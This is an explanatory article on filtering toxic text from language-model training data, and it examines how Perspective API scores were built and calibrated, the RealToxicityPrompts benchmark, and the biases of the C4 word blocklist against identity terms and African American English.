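# Toxicity filtering of language model training data: the DeepMind and C4 studies of 2021 and how they were scored

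## How toxicity was scored in 2020 and 2021

Toxicity filtering is the removal of rude, hateful or otherwise offensive text from a language model's training data. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its ability from a very large body of text, much of it copied from the public web. Some of that text is abusive, and models trained on it sometimes write abuse, so the obvious fix is to remove the abusive text before training.

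In 2021 two groups studied the effects of filtering toxic text from training data. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models on web text after removing documents that a classifier scored as toxic (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, examined a word list that had already been used to clean the same web text. The results depend heavily on tools that were by then common in the field, especially a classifier named Perspective API, which DeepMind used both to filter the training text and to score the models.

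### Pretraining, loss and imitation

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The text comes as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token which really came next gets a little more probability the next time. Researchers track progress with the loss, the average surprise per token:

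$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $x_i$ based on the tokens before it. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. DeepMind's unfiltered model had a loss of 2.40 on held-out web text, so its perplexity was $e^{2.40}$, or about 11. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 11 tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity.

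This formula does not distinguish good text from bad. Suppose 3% of web sentences with a certain opening continue with an insult. The model gets its lowest loss on those sentences by giving insults a probability of 3%, so about 3% of its own continuations of that opening will be insulting. Developers can add post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or refuse to write abuse. GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and the DeepMind models had no such stage, so their output was close to a sample of their training text.

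### How Jigsaw built Perspective

Perspective API is a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1, which moderators can use to sort or hold back comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. DeepMind adopted that definition but warned that it leaves out other harms, such as stereotypes that appear only across many samples of a model's writing.

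The annotation method goes back to a Wikipedia project. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon paid crowd workers to judge whether 115,737 comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages contained personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity. At least ten workers judged each comment. In a random sample, only 0.9% of comments were attacks by majority vote, too few to train a classifier. About two thirds of the collection therefore came from users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those comments were attacks.

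The workers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues tried training on the majority verdict and on the share of workers who saw an attack. Under the second method, a comment that seven of ten workers saw as an attack was labeled 0.7. Training on the shares worked better, even for predicting the majority verdict. It also meant that the output could be read as the fraction of readers who would object.

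Perspective's toxicity model was built in much the same way. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed the process from interviews and Jigsaw's documentation. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. The training comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. On data like Jigsaw's, the classifier had an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment scored above a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time.

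The instructions given to workers were looser than the published definition of toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a critical review of 241 papers on or using the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that workers could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, while the published definition requires both. A comment that was crude but would bother nobody could therefore enter the training data as toxic.

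All of this concerns short comments by people. A web page is a different object, and so is a fragment of machine-written text, and Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier works outside its intended use when it scores a model's output. Long documents have a further problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scored only the first 501 characters of what it received, a limit missing from its documentation. If a researcher sent in a whole page at once, then, the score described its opening paragraph. (Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of the service for December 31, 2026.)

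### What a score of 0.5 means

Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, uses the example of "You are an idiot" scoring 0.8, which means that eight out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. On this reading, the score is a probability, not a measure of severity. A mild but widely recognised insult can therefore score higher than a vicious remark in coded language. Welbl and colleagues also describe the score as a calibrated probability, so 0.7 indicates greater classifier certainty than 0.5, not worse text.

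Hartmann and colleagues dispute the calibration. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores on an artificial dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. No real forum or web corpus has that balance, so in their view the score doesn't match how often toxic text occurs, how severe it is, or how much annotators agree.

Both descriptions can be true of the same number, and a little arithmetic shows how much the difference matters. Take a score $s$ that is correct for a half-toxic dataset, and apply it to a corpus where the toxic share is $\pi$. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same in both places, the chance that a text with that score is toxic is

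$$P = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 1%, close to the rate of attacks among random Wikipedia comments, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% chance of toxicity and a score of 0.9 to about 8%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because real corpora will not satisfy the assumption exactly.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) independently found a gap of this kind. They collected 8.93 million tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 British general election, drew 1,000 of them evenly across the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label them using Jigsaw's definition. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being judged toxic by a majority of the annotators. The formula above gives nearly the same probability for a corpus in which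 one text in ten is toxic, though that may be a coincidence. The annotators could simply have been more tolerant than Jigsaw's crowd workers. They also differed widely from one another, with the strictest marking 103 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic and the most lenient marking 12.

Perspective's ranking of the same tweets was much more reliable than its probabilities, with an AUC of 0.899 against the majority vote. A higher score therefore usually means a more toxic text, and a large difference between two sets of similar texts is informative. The cutoff of 0.5 is a convention, and "toxic" in most of the results from these years means only that Perspective returned 0.5 or more.

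### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test of a model's toxicity came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) started from an open copy of the web text used to train GPT-2, which consisted of about eight million pages linked from Reddit posts with a karma (upvote) score of at least three. They split the pages into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective, and took 25,000 sentences from each of four equal ranges of the toxicity score, because random sampling would have found very few toxic ones.

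They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. After some cleaning, the benchmark held roughly 99,000 prompts, of which 21,744 scored as toxic on their own and 77,272 did not. Toxic sentences usually did not have toxic openings, because the offensive words tended to be in only one half.

To test a model, a researcher has it continue each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. The model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, after dropping the unlikely ones that make up the last 10%, so the 25 continuations differ. Perspective scores each continuation. Two numbers summarise the results:

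- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.
- Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5.

Both numbers describe a model's worst behaviour in 25 tries, not its ordinary behaviour. GPT-2 had a probability of toxicity of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, which sounds as if half of what it wrote was abusive. If all prompts were alike, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. (Prompts are not alike, and the true average rate is therefore somewhat higher.)

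The same arithmetic magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Imagine a model that never writes anything toxic, and suppose that Perspective wrongly flags each continuation with probability $q$, independently of the others. The share of prompts that count as toxic is then

$$1 - (1-q)^{25}$$

For $q$ = 1% this is 22%, and for $q$ = 2% it is 40%, so a model that is never toxic could fail on more than a fifth of the prompts even with a classifier that is right 99 times in 100. In practice the share will be lower because the errors will cluster. A prompt about a gay couple may set off the classifier repeatedly, while a prompt about gardening never does. Still, even a small error rate matters here, and it matters more as models improve. Expected maximum toxicity has a similar weakness, because one mistaken high score determines the maximum even when the other 24 scores are correct.

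The short continuations make toxicity even harder to score. Welbl and colleagues noticed that stopping after 20 tokens can cut a word in two, and that the classifier may mistake what remains of a word like "assistant" for a swearword. Twenty tokens can also be too few for anyone to judge the meaning.

Gehman and colleagues checked the scores by hand, with three of them judging 100 web documents and 100 passages written by GPT-2. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 passages, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.65. The sample was small and the judges had made the benchmark themselves, but lower agreement on GPT-2's writing is what one would expect from a classifier trained on human comments.

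### What Gehman and colleagues found

Every model tested wrote toxic text after non-toxic prompts. The probability of toxicity after these prompts was 0.50 for GPT-3, a far larger successor of GPT-2, and 0.60 for GPT-1, a small older model trained on novels. Training data seemed to matter more than model size. Without a prompt, a model conditioned to write like Wikipedia was clearly less toxic than the rest, and GPT-1 was more toxic.

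Although OpenAI had left out pages from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored at least 0.5, compared with 2.1% in the open copy. Links to at least 63,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

The most direct evidence that models reproduce the toxicity of their training data came from an experiment with GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues sorted the open web text by Perspective score and continued GPT-2's pretraining on the lowest-scoring 2%, about 150,000 documents. They trained another copy on the same number of the highest-scoring documents. They also tried several remedies that required less computation. The table gives the probability of toxicity for each.

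| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Training with "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Raising the probability of non-toxic words | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Banning a list of swearwords and slurs | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
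| Steering with a toxicity classifier (PPLM) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Further training on non-toxic text halved the figure for harmless prompts, while banning swearwords barely changed it. Only PPLM, which uses a second classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text, did better, but it was about 70 times slower than ordinary GPT-2. Because it was so slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, instead of 25. This gave the model fewer chances to fail, so PPLM's results look better than they would in an equal comparison.

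The text a model is trained on can therefore make its output more or less toxic. This made the case for filtering before training look strong, but the experiment had two limitations. GPT-2 had already been trained on the toxic documents during ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a model that is never trained on them. Perspective was also used both to select the non-toxic documents and to score the results. If it tends to score some harmless kind of text as toxic, the retrained model gets less of that text in training, produces less of it, and receives a better score as a result.

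### Identity terms and African American English

By 2020 researchers knew of two such habits. One concerns identity terms, words that name a social group. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". They traced the error to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Roughly a tenth of all the comments were toxic, so by these rounded figures somewhat more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not on such data, but wrong about nearly every gay person who mentions being gay. Jigsaw added harmless sentences with the same words from Wikipedia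 articles to the training data, which reduced the bias on test sentences without removing it.

The other tendency was to flag inoffensive text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many, though not all, African Americans speak. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of 25,000 annotated tweets. It flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English (WAE), their label for the language typical of white neighbourhoods.

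That classifier was their own, and the result is weaker for Perspective. They showed that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an AAE phrasing with the same meaning, at 95%. Across 100,000 randomly chosen tweets, however, the correlation between Perspective's score and AAE was only 0.056. It was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections that researchers had assembled to study abuse, and Gehman and colleagues found 0.16 for their prompts. A correlation cannot separate wrong scores from real differences in content, so the evidence suggests that Perspective is biased but does not establish by how much.

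Part of the error starts with Perspective's annotators, who were not told which dialect a text was probably in. When Sap and colleagues told crowd workers that a tweet was probably in AAE, the workers became significantly less likely to think it could offend anyone.

Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering training data with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and leave models worse at handling it. Their check on model quality could not have detected this, because it measured perplexity averaged over general web text. Further training on non-toxic text raised GPT-2's perplexity by this measure from 18.04 to 18.57. If a dialect supplied one token in a thousand, the loss on it could rise by one point, nearly tripling the perplexity on that dialect, but the overall loss would rise by only 0.001.

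### Measuring the cost for a dialect

Measuring the loss on dialect text separately avoids this problem. A high loss on AAE tweets shows little by itself, since a model trained on edited web pages will have a high loss on any text with unusual spelling. The loss gap is more informative. It is the loss of the model trained on filtered data minus that of the model trained on unfiltered data, measured on the same text. A gap of 0.1 means that filtering raised the perplexity by about 10.5%, because $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105.

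The studies needed a large amount of text with dialect labels, which they took from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Blodgett and colleagues used location data instead of labelling tweets by hand. They collected 59.2 million geolocated tweets sent by 2.8 million users in 2013 and looked up the census block group, a neighbourhood of some 600 to 3,000 people, that each tweet came from. They then assigned each user the average shares of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from.

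A statistical model then learned a vocabulary for each of the four groups. It assumed at first that a user's words came from the four vocabularies in roughly the same proportions as the groups in their neighbourhood, but each tweet could have its own mixture. A tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood that used no AAE words could therefore get a low AAE share. Repeated passes over the data sharpened the vocabularies. For their corpus, Blodgett and colleagues kept users whose language was at least 80% aligned with one group and less than 5% Hispanic or Asian. That left 830,000 tweets aligned with African American neighbourhoods and 7.3 million aligned with white ones.

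The labels pick up a real dialect. Of 31 spellings that linguists associate with AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more typical of the African American vocabulary than of the others. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in the African American corpus as in the white one.

The tweets are weaker as evidence about people. Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics, and the model combines those figures with the words of each tweet. An African American who tweets in standard English can therefore be left out of the African American corpus. The corpus also leans towards casual conversation, because Blodgett and colleagues removed retweets, tweets with links and anything by users with 1,000 or more followers. A loss gap on these tweets measures how well a model handles informal,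 often very short messages from 2013 with distinctive spelling. It is uncertain how well that result applies to essays, news or fiction by African American writers.

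## What the C4 word blocklist removed

Researchers can also study a filter without training a model, by comparing the text it removes with the text it keeps. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), from the Allen Institute, made this comparison for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which contains 365 million English web documents. Google had cleaned the corpus with several rules, one of which removed any document containing a word on a blocklist.

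### How C4 was made

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 to train Google's T5 language model and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop or similar mark. They dropped documents with fewer than five sentences, documents with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and documents that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also removed duplicated text. To remove offensive language, they dropped every document that contained any word on a blocklist.

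The blocklist came from the stock photo company Shutterstock, which used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep those words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. Its engineers called the selection subjective and gave their test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" By that test "sex" belongs on the list, and leaving it out of the suggestions has little effect on a photo search because users can still type the word. C4, however, removed every web page that contained "sex" or any other word on the list.

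Google's team knew the list was crude. Orr (2023) interviewed one of C4's creators in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. The creator said none of the nine engineers working on T5 was "the dataset person". The engineers did not want to decide for themselves what web content was acceptable, and Google would not have let them publish their own list. An existing public list of about 400 words was "the best bad option". The creator described the loss of text by and about marginalised people as "somewhat expected but not intended".

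The choice affected models other than T5. Five years later, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) still described C4 as a common part of the training data for recent models, such as Meta's first LLaMA.

Google released the code for making C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran it and published three versions:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
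|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (the standard C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

Most of the shrinkage came from the rules about punctuation, length and duplicates. The blocklist then removed another 30 million documents (7.6% of what was left), containing 42 billion tokens (21%).

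### One word is enough

The blocklist removed a much larger share of tokens than of documents because the documents it removed were long, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for those that stayed.

A one-word rule will do this even if long documents are no more offensive than short ones. Suppose that each token has the same small chance $h$ of being a listed word. The chance that the blocklist removes a document of $n$ tokens is then

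$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

If $h$ is 1 in 10,000, the rule removes about 4% of documents with 430 tokens, 13% of those with 1,400 and 63% of those with 10,000. For documents that aren't too long, the chance of removal is nearly proportional to length. The average length of the removed documents is then about $\mu(1+c^2)$, where $\mu$ is the average length of all documents (here about 500 tokens) and $c$ is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. A value of 1.34 for $c$ gives 1,400 tokens. Web pages vary a great deal in length, so that value is plausible, and length alone might explain the whole difference. (Listed words really cluster on certain pages, so the model is only a rough one.)

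In practice, the blocklist was partly a filter against long documents. It would remove a court judgment for quoting one obscenity but keep a short abusive post that used no listed word. Even listed words sometimes got through. Orr cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found "swastika", which is on the list, more than 72,000 times in C4, possibly because the list has changed since 2019. Shutterstock invites anyone to add to it.

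The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary. Raffel and colleagues derived the vocabulary from the cleaned text, which no longer contained the listed words, so T5 has no single token for "sex" and its tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

It is unknown whether the blocklist improved the model. Raffel and colleagues pretrained a model on an unfiltered version of C4 for comparison, but that version lacked deduplication and the sentence rules as well as the blocklist, so any difference in benchmark scores could have come from those other steps.

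### What the removed documents were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and used a clustering algorithm to divide it into 50 groups by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that were frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. Sixteen of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

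The other 69% included clusters of hate speech, and a cluster about politics can contain both a parliamentary debate and a racist rant. The sexual clusters could also include advice on contraception. The clustering shows that the blocklist removed many documents that weren't pornographic, but people would have to read the documents to work out its error rate.

The next analysis asked whether documents that mention certain groups were especially likely to go. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "African American". For each pattern they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a mention and removal by the blocklist. In its standard form, with $t$ for "the document mentions the term" and $r$ for "the blocklist removes the document", this is

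$$\mathrm{PMI}(t, r) = \ln\frac{p(t, r)}{p(t)\,p(r)} = \ln\frac{p(r \mid t)}{p(r)}$$

The second form, which is easier to read, compares the removal rate among documents that mention the term with the rate among all documents. The blocklist removed 7.6% of documents overall, so a PMI of 0 means it removed 7.6% of those that mention the term, and a PMI of 1 means it removed about 21%.

The terms for sexual orientation (lesbian, gay, heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual) had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" is the only one of these that doesn't name a minority. Its high value suggests that the blocklist tended to remove text about sexuality in general, and that it removed text about gay people because such text often mentions sexuality. For example, an article on same-sex marriage is very likely to contain the word "sex".

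Ambiguous words make the comparison with race less reliable. The patterns for racial groups included "black" and "white", which mostly match colours on the web, and the pattern "straight" also matches roads and hair. Such matches pull the PMI towards the value for ordinary text, so the blocklist could have removed a larger share of documents about Black people than the figures indicate.

A high PMI could also be justified if most documents containing the word "lesbian" were pornographic. To check, Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents for each of the words "lesbian" and "gay". They found that 11 of the documents mentioning "lesbian" (22%) and 18 of those mentioning "gay" (36%) were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were small, the true shares could plausibly range from roughly 13% to 35% for "lesbian"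 and 24% to 50% for "gay".

Most of these documents were of the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but a large minority were not. That is a poor record for a filter, though better than the phrase "removes text about gay people" suggests. The sample covers only removed documents, so it cannot be used to estimate how much inoffensive writing on gay life remained in C4.

### Removal by dialect

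Dodge and colleagues could not know who had written a web page and thought it wrong to guess, so they looked at dialect. They used the model that Blodgett and colleagues had fitted to geolocated tweets. The model estimates the probability that a document belongs to each of four categories: African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English (WAE) and other. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable category.

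The blocklist removed 42% of the AAE documents and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the WAE documents and 7.2% of the rest. (These rates average about 6.3%, but the document counts give 7.6%, so one set of figures must be slightly off, though not by enough to affect the comparison.) In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents counted as WAE, 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% as AAE.

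AAE was already very rare in the text that reached the blocklist, so the removal of 42% of AAE documents does not explain why AAE makes up only 0.07% of C4. C4 has 365 million documents, so 0.07% is about 255,000. If those are the 58% that survived, there were about 440,000 before the blocklist, which is 0.11% of the 395 million documents at that stage. Had AAE made up even 1% of those documents, it would still have made up about 0.6% after the blocklist.

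Part of the reason African American English (AAE) is rare in C4 must be that edited pages outnumber casual writing on the web. C4's other rules may have made it rarer. One removed lines without end punctuation, which lyrics and chat messages often lack. Another removed pages that a language detector wasn't confident were English, and the detector may be less confident about pages in AAE. Dodge and colleagues compared only the versions with and without the blocklist, so they didn't measure how the earlier rules affected dialect.

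Part of the association between dialect and removal behind the 42% figure is built into the method. The blocklist contains a reclaimed slur that is common in informal AAE, and a dialect model trained on tweets will treat that word as evidence of AAE. A page containing the word is therefore more likely to be labeled AAE, and the blocklist is certain to remove it.

Whether the labels were right at all is a question that Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, put to native speakers. They first repeated the count with the same model and found 447,032 AAE documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Then three annotators who had grown up with AAE and had studied linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the texts. They found recognisable features of AAE in fewer than half:

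| Model's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The model was wrong most often where it assigned the highest probabilities. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and names of rap artists, such as Lil Wayne. These lists share vocabulary with the tweets but contain no sentences in any dialect. The annotators also found a text in Hawaiian Creole. About 42% of the labels were correct, weighted by the number of documents in each row of the table. The table covers some 60,000 of the 280,604 documents. Most of the 280,604 had a probability below 0.5, and the annotators did not check labels in that range.

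C4 therefore contains even less AAE than 0.07%. The labelling errors also seem to have led Dodge and colleagues to understate the effect of the blocklist. The annotators found AAE more often among the removed documents than among those that stayed. If that pattern holds beyond the sample, the blocklist removed a larger share of AAE than the 37% calculated from the labels. The sample of removed texts was small, however, at about a quarter of the total.

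### What kind of AAE remained

A count of AAE documents includes rap lyrics and advertisements as well as conversations. Deas and colleagues wanted to know how much of the AAE in C4 resembled everyday speech, so they searched the labelled documents for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Nearly 15% of the documents had a match without the blocklist, and 12% with it. These are probably underestimates, since no collection has every song and small changes in spelling can prevent a match.

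The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author. Others came from companies that imitate AAE in their social media posts, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

The blocklist also reduced the frequency of all the African American English features that Deas and colleagues tracked. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature without the blocklist but ranked much lower with it. This omission has nothing to do with swearing, so it probably declined because people who write that way are writing informally, and informal writing contains more of the listed words.

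A good deal of objectionable text still got past the blocklist. The annotators considered 28.9% of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate for a language model to write, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many got through because the writer had replaced letters with asterisks or used a variant spelling. The rates were higher without the blocklist, so it did some of what Google's engineers wanted. But the percentages are uncertain, because the annotators agreed barely more than chance on appropriateness and no more than chance on stereotypes.

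Deas and colleagues applied the same dialect model to 11 other collections of training text, using samples for the largest. The AAE share varied far more between collections than between C4 with and without its blocklist:

| Collection | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
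| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, is at the top of the table, and FineWeb-Edu, for which a classifier selected pages of educational value, is at the bottom. The model mislabels many documents, so small differences between rows mean little, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a 200-fold range. Choosing pages that look like textbooks excludes far more AAE than a list of swearwords does.

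Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave AAE documents lower average scores than WAE documents, making them more likely to be removed. The labelling problem is serious here because the study counted documents as AAE if their probability of being AAE was at least 0.8, and in that range its own annotators had confirmed less than a third of the labels in C4. The filters may therefore have been giving low scores to mislabelled text, such as lists of rappers' names.

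Their second test avoids the problem by using texts of known origin. Most of the filters scored transcripts of spoken AAE above tweets and hip hop lyrics. This is somewhat encouraging, but such transcripts are scarce on the web, so few would end up in the training data even if a filter scored them highly.

### Blocklists compared with classifiers

Few developers who filter for harmful text today rely on a word list alone. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models. Some developers used toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites or comparisons with high-quality text, but the developers of many models did not mention filtering at all. Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on the same web text and counted whose names the filters removed.

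Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used software to pick out people's names and match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender, place of birth and sometimes ethnic group. An average sample had 128,025 mentions of people, and two thirds of these were of Western men. They used "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

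| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, score of 0.8 or more | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
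| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers worked on single sentences, so the first row cannot be compared with the removal rates for C4, where one listed word removes the whole document. Comparing the columns is still useful. C4's word list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. It removed mentions of post-colonial people somewhat less often than mentions of Westerners, which is unexpected given the dialect results.

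Pornography accounts for part of the gender difference. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the top five before filtering. The words that most often triggered the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and because the test used sentences about named people, it probably matched the names of some politicians and novelists. The second most frequent match for the Hatebase list was the phrase "married to".

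Perspective removed about 0.1% of mentions and treated the four groups almost alike, apparently the best result in the table. This bears directly on the DeepMind experiments, which used the same classifier, but it rests on very few removals. For post-colonial women, 0.11% is about six mentions per sample, so the test could easily miss a real difference between groups. The cutoff of 0.8 is also high, and a lower one would remove more text, probably including more harmless sentences with borderline scores. Finally, the test used the names of people famous enough to be in Wikidata, and a classifier that scores the word "gay" as toxic may not do the same for the name of a gay senator.

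The last two filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, removed far more than the other filters and affected men more. They did little to reduce toxicity. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary words for groups as well as names. It audited four pretraining filters, including C4's word list, and three guardrails, which are separate models that screen a deployed system's inputs and outputs. Its main dataset was 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. C4's list accounted for 47.3% of the flagged sentences that mentioned men and 61.4% of those that mentioned women. The figures were 48.5% for cisgender people and 76.8%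 for transgender people.

These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not give the chance that a filter will remove a mention of a transgender person. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 10 sentences about the first group, 5 of them flagged by the word list, and 4 about the second, 3 of them flagged by the word list. The word list's rates are then 50% and 75%, although it flagged more sentences about the first group. The audit does establish that when at least one filter flags a sentence about women or transgender people, C4's list is especially likely to have flagged it.

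The guardrails were not used to select the sentences, so their results are easier to interpret. Meta's Llama-Guard rated 30.1% of the flagged sentences about women unsafe, compared with 19.4% for men, and 38.1% for transgender people, compared with 21.5% for cisgender people. The other two guardrails also rated sentences about women and transgender people unsafe more often. The comparison doesn't account for what the sentences said, so some of the gap between women and men may reflect more sexual content in the sentences about women.

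For Central Americans, C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates so close to 100% seem more likely to come from a batch of near-identical pages, perhaps advertisements, than from a general prejudice against the region.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a film review that describes a character as a stand-in for the transgender activist Sylvia Rivera. One of the four filters, the classifier from the Dolma corpus, had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The 88.5% is probably too high as an error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where a filter is most likely to be wrong. There were also only two readers, and they disagreed on 15% of the judgments.

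### The advice against blocklists

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training sets from web text. They reasoned that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and where, as with a slur that members of a group have reclaimed, and that an insult or a sexual innuendo can contain no listed word. A blocklist therefore removes some harmless text and misses some offensive text. A longer list catches more offensive text but also removes more harmless text.

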